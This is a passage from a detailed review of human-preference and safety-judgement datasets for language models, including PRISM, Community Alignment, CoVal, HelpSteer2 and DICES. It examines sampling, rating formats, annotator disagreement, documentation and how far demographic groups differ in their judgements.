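| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
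| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The pattern was similar for the other fine-tuning methods. With independent answers, most win rates were between 49% and 62%, and the highest was 68%. With negatively correlated answers, most fine-tuned models had win rates of about 70% to 90%. Using 21 models was only slightly better than using one, so adding more models will probably not give a builder a range of values.

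The results are less uniform than Zhang and colleagues' summary suggests. For secular-rational values, fine-tuning on negatively correlated answers led to win rates of only 55% to 70%. The models' existing lean towards those values doesn't explain the difference, because they also leaned towards self-expression, where the gains were large. Putting examples in the instructions did not teach survival values at all. The smaller Llama model had a win rate of 43% with negatively correlated examples, below the 49% it had with PRISM's original answers.

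The GRPO results are also hard to compare. Some models trained on PRISM's original answers began replying "no" to almost everything, so Zhang and colleagues often used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model when the candidate answers were independent. A stronger penalty also limits how high the win rate can go. The DPO comparison doesn't have this problem, because the penalty for each model and target value was the same whichever answers they used.

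### How much the experiment proves

The same AI judge labelled the training data and evaluated the results, which is a concern. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with their own for 120 pairs of answers to PRISM prompts. Its agreement score was 85.8% on the traditional to secular-rational dimension and 78.3% on the other, with half credit when only the judge or only the researchers called a tie.

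These errors barely weaken the negative result, because the judge applied much the same standard of "traditional" when labelling and when marking, whatever that standard was. If a model can't learn even the judge's own preference from independently sampled answers, the answers probably don't differ enough in the relevant way. Inaccuracy in the judge is a less likely explanation, because the same judge produced high win rates once the answers varied more.

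The positive result is weaker. A judge that assesses answers on one value alone is much easier to learn from than a person, who also cares about accuracy, length and tone. The win rates don't show whether the adapted models were still helpful. Some of them started labeling their answers with a value. One began an answer about a sustainable garden with "For the Budget-Conscious", and another began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". A judge looking for signs of a value might reward such labels, but a reader would probably find them odd. When Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment itself, they instructed the model to leave out such phrases.

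Two dimensions also cannot cover everything people disagree about. This again matters more for the positive result, as Zhang and colleagues accept. If ordinary sampling fails on two of the best-known differences in values, it can't be relied on for subtler ones. Negatively correlated sampling succeeded on both, but that doesn't mean it would reveal, for example, how much people want a chatbot to respect a family's privacy. Zhang and colleagues point to examples where the answers varied in ways that fit neither dimension, and hope work with the dataset will provide a better test.

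The method also depends on a single model's version of diversity, because Llama wrote every candidate answer in Community Alignment. For the first message of a conversation, participants saw three answers written together plus the default, and for later messages four written together. If Llama's version of a religious reply is a caricature, religious participants may reject it and appear to prefer secular ones. This risk seems real, given that the survey's "traditional" explanation of how mitochondria came to be part of human cells credits a "divine hand". Many religious people would presumably prefer the biological explanation. The experiment can't detect this problem, because the judge is as likely to reward a caricature as a good answer.

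### Who writes the prompts

The prompts similarly limit what a dataset can reveal. A participant who only sees requests for travel tips can't show what they think a chatbot should say about euthanasia.

Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants write all their own prompts, but steered them towards disagreement. Each person was asked to hold six conversations, two of each type:

- unguided, in which they could talk about anything
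- values-guided, about something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics
- controversy-guided, about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree

The type of conversation significantly affected how diverse the prompts were. The unguided conversations provide a baseline, though even these came from paid study participants rather than users with a problem to solve.

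Participants who write their own prompts can raise subjects that no researcher would have thought of, and they judge answers to questions they chose to ask. But researchers lose control over which questions each person asks. Only one person judged the answers to each PRISM prompt, so if a Chilean and a Briton prefer different kinds of answer, it's hard to know whether they disagree or merely asked different questions.

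In PRISM, up to four of the 21 models replied to a participant's opening message, each instructed to use no more than 50 words. The limit kept participants from favouring answers for their length and reduced fatigue, but it also removed the long, detailed answers that chatbot users often get. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. These were more alike than the first set, and participants gave them closer scores. The later turns are therefore more like an ordinary chat but provide less information about what people prefer.

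Community Alignment mixes the two approaches. Participants did not write the opening prompt in 62,295 of its 90,256 conversations (69%). Llama generated 1,146 such prompts in English, and professionals translated them into the other four languages. As a result, at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, and researchers can compare their choices directly. Participants wrote the opening prompts of the other conversations, with the same guidance as in PRISM's values-guided type. They also wrote every later prompt in all conversations.

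The prepared prompts avoid many of the subjects on which values matter most. Zhang and colleagues told Llama not to write about politics, human rights, misinformation, or physical, mental or emotional health. That would presumably exclude "I'm struggling with a loss", the example they use to justify the method. Religious and secular views of grief can appear in Community Alignment only if a participant raises the subject, and then usually nobody else judges the same answers, so there is nothing to compare. The answers that more than one person judges are mostly about subjects such as shopping, travel, writing and careers. Participants are also judging answers to someone else's request, and Zhang and colleagues note that people in their survey might apply different criteria to answers to their own requests.

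OpenAI had the most control over its prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a second release from the company's collective alignment study, uses synthetic prompts. OpenAI based them on twelve principles in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec that people could plausibly see as matters of value, including "Be empathetic", "Express uncertainty" and "Refuse neutrally and succinctly". One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without being sued.

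OpenAI also sought variety in the answers. A model described different views of what an ideal answer would be, then wrote answers that simulated those views. OpenAI drew four of these answers at random for each prompt, and participants ranked them. This method has the same aim as negatively correlated sampling, but the random draw can leave out a minority view that the model simulated. Both methods are also limited to the views that the model can produce.

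Participants judged up to 20 prompts each, and 986 prompts remained after cleaning. With about 1,000 participants, this provides many judgements per prompt on disputes that might seldom arise in real conversations. It is an efficient way to check a company's rules but a poor way to discover what they miss, because the subjects come from the rules themselves. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of synthetic prompts affects which trade-offs are visible. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with its Model Spec, but this finding applied to the cases and answers it showed them. People might agree with most of the rules and still object to the lack of a rule about something else.

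Builders could combine some of these advantages by collecting prompts from participants and then showing a selection of them to many other people, with deliberately varied answers. The prompts would be closer to what people want to ask, and enough people would judge the answers to each one to reveal disagreement. Somebody would still have to select the prompts and remove personal details, and most participants would still be judging answers to someone else's question. None of the three teams built its shared prompts this way.

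## What is recorded: choices, ratings, reasons and personal details

The simplest way to record a participant's preference is to have them click on the best candidate answer. People can choose quickly, and they don't have to agree on what a score of 70 means. But a click doesn't show how much better they thought the chosen answer was.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models that answer three prompts. On one prompt, model B makes a critical medical error and model A doesn't. On the other two, B has slightly better spelling and style. A developer who only counts wins would pick B, which wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 units and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is ahead by 99.6. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no training algorithm that uses only such comparisons can find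 the most preferred model in every case.

The Bradley–Terry formula can't show how much better one answer is than another, because it only uses how often people choose each answer. Nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the formula would treat correcting either one as an equally large improvement. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so even how often people choose each answer can't be observed.

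### Ratings

PRISM's participants instead scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues wanted to capture the strength of preferences, and they point out that researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings.

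The main weakness is that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Suppose two people judge the replies to the grieving user. One gives the religious reply 70 and the secular reply 60, while the other gives them 20 and 90. Counting choices produces a tie, but the secular reply has the higher average score, 75 to 45. That result is sensible if the second person cares much more about the difference. If that person simply uses the whole slider for everything, averaging gives them seven times as much influence for no good reason.

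Researchers can rescale the scores so that every participant has the same average and spread. This corrects for differences in how people use the rating scale, but it also removes some real differences in how much they liked the responses. A participant who disliked almost everything the models wrote ends up with the same average as one who liked almost all of it.

PRISM's raw scores also bunch at 1, 50 and 100, because some participants pushed the slider to one end or never moved it. A score of 50 can therefore mean a mediocre answer or no judgement. Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to collect rankings, or both rankings and ratings.

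Money is another possible scale. Whitfill and Slocum asked five participants how much they would pay to replace the worse answer in a pair with the better one, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Participants reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The amounts were evidently more than noise, although this test obviously favours a model trained on amounts.

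Nobody actually paid, however, and five dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each participant's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This reduces the effect of wealth, but also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel. That loss matters less for their purpose of modeling one developer's preferences than it would for a dataset meant to compare people.

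In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and choices for the same pairs of answers, so the two can be compared directly. They extended HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

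The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, participants still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point rating evidently misses small differences that people notice when they compare answers directly. A graded choice records some information about how strong a preference is and takes only one click, so it seems a good compromise, although "much better" may also mean different things to different people.

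### Stated and observed preferences

Researchers can also ask people what they want from AI in general. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, they rated how important certain qualities were in a model, from 0 to 100. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89. They did not agree on whether a model should share their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

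The scores roughly followed a bell curve, with most participants in the middle rather than split into two camps. Some of those in the middle may have had no firm opinion.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had performed on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two sets of ratings were closely related, except for safety. Both were at most weakly correlated with participants' survey answers.

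Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may have had no conversation in which it came up, or may have thought every answer was unsafe. The highest-rated model also continued the conversation, so a participant might have chosen an offensive model because it was more fun to talk to.

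There may also be a statistical reason, since the ratings after conversations were bunched near the top of the scale and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Those ratings were also participants' own accounts of why they chose an answer, so PRISM's result is mostly a comparison of two kinds of self-report. The result is still a good reason not to treat a survey about AI as a substitute for judgements of actual answers, but it doesn't show that those judgements are closer to what people really want.

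### Reasons

Written reasons can help explain a choice. PRISM's participants wrote an average of 29 words about each conversation as a whole. In Community Alignment, participants explained 44% of their individual choices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasons tied to a particular choice may be easier to use in training.

The evidence from HelpSteer2 is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and another to name the answer only. The model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on a standard test of reward models, and the other scored 90.0. This is only one way to use reasons, and later methods may do better. For now, the stronger argument for collecting reasons is that people can read them to learn what participants objected to.

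### How CoVal turns reasons into scores

OpenAI's CoVal records reasons in a more structured form, as rubrics. For each prompt, participants went through three steps:

1. They ranked four candidate answers.
2. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do something, a negative one meant that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared.
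3. If they wished, they wrote and rated criteria of their own.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" or a demand that the model both stay neutral and take a side. This left around 15,000 criteria for the 986 prompts, or about 15 per prompt. For the prompt about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and did not want the model to hint that poorer people are lazy.

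To score an answer, the team adds up the contributions of all the criteria it meets and divides by the highest achievable total. If n people rated a criterion, its contribution is

mean rating × n^(1/4)

A criterion with an average of +6 from 16 people contributes 6 × 2 = 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion with +10 from one person contributes 10 × 1 = 10. If these were the only two criteria, an answer that met just the first would score 12/22, or about 55%.

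In this formula, the number of people who rate a criterion has little influence. One person's +10 outweighs an average of +6 from seven people, but not from eight. This matters because participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each of those criteria has only one rating, from the person who cared enough to write it. Nobody knows whether the others would have agreed. The formula can also hide disagreement. If half the participants rate a criterion +10 and the other half −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that everyone finds irrelevant.

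The dataset has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria and their ratings, including criteria that conflict. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and chose up to four highly rated, compatible ones per prompt. An answer's CoVal-core score is the share of these criteria that it meets.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In CoVal-full, one participant wants the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, while another wants it to explain the Islamic context. CoVal-core leaves out both requests and includes others for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

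### How well the scores predict preferences

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, a language model revised the crowd's favourite answer once to meet more of the criteria and once to be more helpful and clear in general. Then 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, ranked the two revisions and the original answer.

Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in just over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's average order better, matching it on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. This gap is expected when people disagree. If 70% of participants prefer one answer to another, a method that always predicts the majority's choice will match the crowd but be wrong about 30% of participants.

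The test may have been fairly easy because one of the three answers had been written to satisfy the criteria. The scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core when applied to the original study's four answers, which were meant to express different views. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because the answers differed. Even so, the lower figures may better indicate how well the scores work for disputes about values.

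The two versions also ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, which Hitzig and colleagues take as a sign that CoVal-core preserves most of the signal. It does preserve most of the signal they measured, which is the crowd's average order. But minority views have little effect on an average, so the result is weak evidence that four criteria are enough to represent the people who disagreed.

### Why several people should judge the same item

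A single judgement can't reveal disagreement, and a few judgements can give a misleading impression of it. Suppose a third of people consider a chatbot's reply unsafe. If a researcher asks three people at random and takes a majority vote, the reply will be labelled safe about 74% of the time and unsafe the other 26%. The label depends partly on who happened to be asked, and neither label shows that a third of people object.

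*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset with far more judgements per item, collected to study such disagreements. DICES contains safety judgements rather than choices between answers, so it isn't strictly a preference dataset. Its conversations come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Participants judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

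The dataset has two parts. In DICES-990, 173 participants in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. Each participant saw only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 sets of judgements. In DICES-350, 123 participants in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Comparisons between groups are more reliable in DICES-350 because every group saw the same conversations.

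In DICES-350, participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a participant's overall judgement of the reply "unsafe". About a third of the overall judgements were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They later removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were fairly balanced by ethnicity, but 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest band. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may well have been less careful, but a quality check like this can still change whom a dataset represents.

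Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the participants' majority vote in 34% of them. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed, or they may have applied company rules that most people find too strict. Researchers can't tell which from the separate judgements, but they can see which conversations are in dispute and who objected.

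### Releasing each person's judgements

Collecting several judgements of an answer is of limited use to other researchers if the release contains only their average. An average score of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone found the answer acceptable, or that half gave it a 5 and half gave it a 1. With the individual ratings, researchers can tell these cases apart and try different ways of combining the scores.

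In HelpSteer2, filtering removed much of the disagreement between annotators. Three to five people judged most pairs of answers. For the graded choices, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements per pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely, and then the pairs whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 before the last step and to 0.878 after it.

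Agreement is bound to rise when researchers discard the people who disagree. The higher agreement that Wang and colleagues present as evidence of reliable data therefore reflects a real improvement only if the discarded judgements were careless. Removing sincere judgements would only make the data look more reliable.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, looked at what such cleaning removes. The researchers obtained and released the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. Leaving aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, participants disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's.

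The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements by hand. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref ones. Errors in the answers contributed to 24% and 14%. Other disagreements arose because the prompt was ambiguous, or because people differed over formatting or over when a model should refuse. Classifying the causes takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same cases. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss most disagreement as carelessness, and they suggest that much of it concerns style rather than deeply held values.

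Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite HelpSteer2's release of individual judgements as a practice others should follow. NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 dataset includes individual preferences and short reasons from up to three people for each of 40,476 samples.

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompts, which is hard to reconcile with HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Its advantage over those datasets is the larger number of people per prompt. Three people can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split with any confidence. Ten still give only a rough estimate, but they are much more likely to include someone with a minority view.

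| Dataset | What each person records | People per item | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | 1 | For each conversation |
| Community Alignment | The best of four answers | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | For 44% of choices |
| CoVal | A ranking of four answers, and ratings of criteria | About 17 on average | Optional, as criteria |
| HelpSteer2 | A five-point rating of each answer, and a graded choice | Usually 3 to 5 | For each choice |
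| DICES-350 | "Yes", "no" or "unsure" on 16 safety questions | 104 after removals | None |

### Personal details

A participant code links one person's judgements, but comparing older and younger people also requires their ages. Aroyo and colleagues treat personal details such as age as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, so finding a difference between groups doesn't by itself explain it.

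PRISM links each score to an unusually detailed profile of the person who gave it, which also makes that person easier to identify. The profile includes education, employment, religion and experience with AI. Participants also described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI in their own words.

Kirk and colleagues let people describe their ethnicity and religion freely, since no fixed list would suit every country. They received 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion, which they had to group for analysis. They first used GPT-4 Turbo, which made errors such as classifying "american" as White. Two of the researchers then checked the results, using participants' answers to Prolific's own questions where available. The final "Other" category includes both Indigenous and Arab participants, so an average for that group would mean very little. PRISM also contains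 the original descriptions, so other researchers can group people differently.

### Documentation

People who reuse a dataset usually had no part in collecting it, so they depend on its documentation. PRISM has both a data statement and a dataset card. A data statement is a structured account of where language data came from, including who produced it and under what conditions. A dataset card is a similar description that accompanies a dataset on a hosting site.

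PRISM's data statement covers the project's purpose, the participants, the language, the recruitment platform, pay and known problems. It gives the collection dates, which help explain why people talked about Christmas and the Israel-Hamas war. It also reports that half of the 12 researchers worked in industry and half in universities. Some details affect how others should interpret the scores. For example, the models often ignored the 50-word limit, averaging 89 words per answer. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher, so length may still have influenced participants.

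Good documentation also lets readers catch mistakes. According to PRISM's data statement, an automated filter flagged 0.06% of the texts as potentially harmful, but the team's detailed counts list 634 flagged texts out of 106,554, which is 0.6%. Among participants' own prompts, the rate is 1.7%. Anyone planning to train a model on the data would need the counts to find the correct rates.

Some documentation is also machine-readable. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format with a field for participants' demographics and uses DICES as an example. If many datasets used such a field, researchers could search for those that include older participants, for example. They would still need fuller documentation to learn how the builders recruited those participants and whom the builders removed.

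Documentation of commercial models is much less detailed. According to an analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, after 2022 the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting the backgrounds and training of the people who judged their models' answers.

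## How far demographic groups differ in their preferences

Demographic groups often differ on average in what they want from a chatbot, but people within each group usually differ far more than the groups do. Builders of preference datasets usually recruit by traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and country, which makes sense if people with different traits have different preferences. Recruitment platforms already record these traits, and censuses provide population figures that a sample can be matched to. Quotas for religion are rarer, although PRISM recorded participants' religion.

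### Three ways to measure a difference

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people choose between a religious and a secular reply to the grieving user. Sixty of the older people choose the religious reply, compared with 40 of the younger ones. The groups differ by 20 percentage points, a gap that would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size.

Age explains much less of the variation between people. If a share p of people choose one of two options, the variance is p(1−p). Half of the 200 people chose the religious reply, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average differs from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Age therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variation. The other 96% is disagreement among people in the same age group.

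Age also poorly predicts what any one person wants. Guessing "religious" for every older person and "secular" for every younger one would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% when guessing without knowing someone's age.

Sometimes a real difference between groups doesn't help predict what a person will choose at all. Suppose the same people choose between a polite reply and a curt one, and 90 of the older people and 70 of the younger people prefer the polite reply. The best guess is then that a person will choose the polite reply, whatever their age.

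| | Religious or secular reply | Polite or curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Older people choosing the first | 60% | 90% |
| Younger people choosing the first | 40% | 70% |
| Average difference | 20 points | 20 points |
| Variation that age explains | 4% | About 6% |
| Correct guesses without knowing age | 50% | 80% |
| Correct guesses knowing age | 60% | 80% |

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group average applies to each individual in the group. If a chatbot gave every older user a religious reply because older people prefer it on average, 40 of these 100 people would get the reply they didn't want.

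Groups can differ in their preferences even when group membership predicts individuals' judgements badly. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why by treating a judgement as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, a shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and a personal remainder. The remainder has variance σ² for one person but σ²/n for the average of n people, while the shift stays the same size. In the example of the grieving user, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.49 for one person, which hides a shift of 0.1. For the average of 100 people it is 0.05, so the shift becomes visible.

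### What PRISM's participants talked about

Kirk and colleagues tested whether different demographic groups start conversations about different topics. Software sorted 70% of PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics. For each topic, they estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance that a participant would raise it, controlling for conversation type.

They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level. If identity made no difference, about 1% would pass that test by chance, so some of the differences are almost certainly real. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants, and people from every other region asked about abortion less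 often than Americans. But the 11% only reflects how many differences the sample was large enough to detect. It doesn't measure how big they are or how much of the variation they explain.

The topics also overlapped heavily. Kirk and colleagues grouped similar prompts into small clusters and found that 84% of the clusters came from a mix of people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when people asked identical questions, they disagreed about which answers were good. Topic choice therefore can't account for all the disagreement in PRISM, though 14 people are too few to show whether religion accounts for it.

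Model preferences also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Small samples weaken this evidence. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, with the top ten models almost level, and some of PRISM's regional groups have fewer than 100 people.

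### What DICES shows about safety judgements

DICES is better suited to comparing groups, because many people judged each conversation. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 252 participants' judgements across both parts of the dataset. They begin with a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black participants, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White participants.

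Race explains only about 11% of the variation in whether these 48 people chose "unsafe", although the 34-point gap is large and the history of racist violence in the United States offers an obvious explanation for it. Guessing each person's answer from their race would be right for 32 of them, compared with 25 for guessing "unsafe" every time. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is presumably smaller.

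In a statistical model of all the conversations that allowed for some participants being stricter and some conversations being worse, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. The estimated odds of an "unsafe" rating were 53.5% lower for East Asian women than for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White participants to withhold a "safe" rating. Age also mattered, but the direction is uncertain because the paper's main text associates greater age with fewer "safe" ratings, while a figure caption associates it with fewer "unsafe" ones.

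The demographic traits in the model and the phase of data collection together explain 28% of the variation, or 30% when their combinations are included. These figures do not isolate the effect of demographics, because the phases used different participants and partly different conversations, and Homan and colleagues report that phase was linked to the largest differences.

### How much demographics explain

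Newer estimates that isolate the role of demographics are much lower. Wang and colleagues compared people who had judged the same text in three datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (Reddit comments rated for offensiveness) or 6.2% in D3CODE (online comments rated by people in many countries). Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

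These small shares can still correspond to sizeable gaps between groups. If two groups are the same size and answers to a question are evenly split overall, the explained share is the square of the difference between the groups' averages. A share of 1.7% would then mean a gap of about 13 percentage points, and 6.2% a gap of about 25. Traits may also explain more in combination than one at a time.

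Wang and colleagues then asked language models to predict the judgements, with and without each participant's demographic profile. When the models were given the profile and told to reason about it, their accuracy in predicting individual judgements hardly changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%. But the correlation between their average prediction for a text and people's average judgement rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

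Part of this gain probably had little to do with any particular group. Without profiles, the models predicted for 37% of texts that under a tenth of people would be offended, but this was true of only 17%. Adding profiles led the models to predict more disagreement, which lowered the 37% to about 26%.

Studies can also calculate percentages of variance from different totals. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines labels of sexist tweets and attributes 92% of the variance to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Wang and colleagues excluded differences between texts from their total, so their figures aren't comparable with these. In the tweet data, participants from Africa had 0.06 times the reference group's odds of labelling a tweet sexist. Even a difference that large can explain little of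 the overall variation if few participants belong to the group.

Some reported group effects may come from a few unusual people. If one person judges hundreds of comments harshly, and an analysis treats those judgements as independent, that person's whole group will look strict. To avoid this, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, gave each participant a separate baseline when they analysed four datasets of harmful language. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own.

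In one dataset, the effect of age on hatefulness ratings depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Other effects depended on the text. For example, hateful words affected older participants' ratings more than younger participants' ratings.

Maurer and colleagues also tested whether such effects would recur by randomly splitting D3CODE's 4,309 participants into two halves. The halves had a similar make-up and had judged the same comments, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. Dataset builders should therefore be cautious about any group difference found in a single sample, especially a much smaller one.

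### Predicting one person's judgements

If demographics predict little about individual preferences, a model might learn more from each person's past choices. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on five tasks, including the safety judgements in DICES-350. They gave it the text with either the participant's age, gender, race and education, or only a code identifying the participant.

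When the model had data on other judgements by the same people, demographics improved its predictions, but the code improved them much more. Adding demographics to the code made no substantial difference. For people the model had no data on, neither demographics nor the code helped noticeably.

The model seems to have used demographics to identify individuals, and apparently learned little about how groups judge texts. The gains were largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. There was no consistent gain for people who shared a common profile. All the participants lived in the US and the researchers used only four traits, so country, religion or politics might have predicted people's judgments better.

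*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods that predict a person's ratings from their past behaviour, without using demographics. Across 46 English-language datasets, the methods did worse for people who often disagreed with others. The average squared error rose by 0.025 on a normalised scale, or about 0.4 on a five-point scale, for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference.

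Data quality could partly explain this, since someone who clicks at random will both disagree with others and be hard to predict. But sincere people who disagree with others would also be hard to predict if the methods lean towards the average when a prediction is uncertain. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate predictions could write guidelines that increase agreement. This would be a bad choice for a preference dataset, because the predictions would improve as a result of participants no longer expressing some of their differences.

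### Training models on different groups' feedback

The studies discussed so far concern people's judgements, but differences in those judgements matter less if they disappear when a model is trained on them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they disappear in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each person rated five answers, and on average about three people rated each answer.

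Men rated toxicity 18% lower than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated the answers 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably differences in the odds of giving a higher rating. An 18% reduction in odds would turn a 50% chance into 45%.

People within each group still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but this is less striking because it counts a 4 and a 5 for the same answer as disagreement.

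They then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The differences were small but statistically significant:

- Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback.
- Models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.6 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' feedback.
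- Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's feedback.

This is good evidence that the choice of participants affects a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that one group's feedback produces a better model, because GPT-4o-mini rated all the models by a single standard of emotional awareness. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on Black participants' feedback, but nobody asked them.

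The way Ali and colleagues processed the ratings mattered at least as much as who gave them. Training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 points after they converted the same ratings to a yes-or-no scale. They also compared several ways of handling disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
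| Average rating per answer | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating also provides more training data, which could explain some of its advantage. The consensus version must have been very small, given how rarely people agreed. But averaging leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On toxicity, the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback.

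### Small groups and coarse categories

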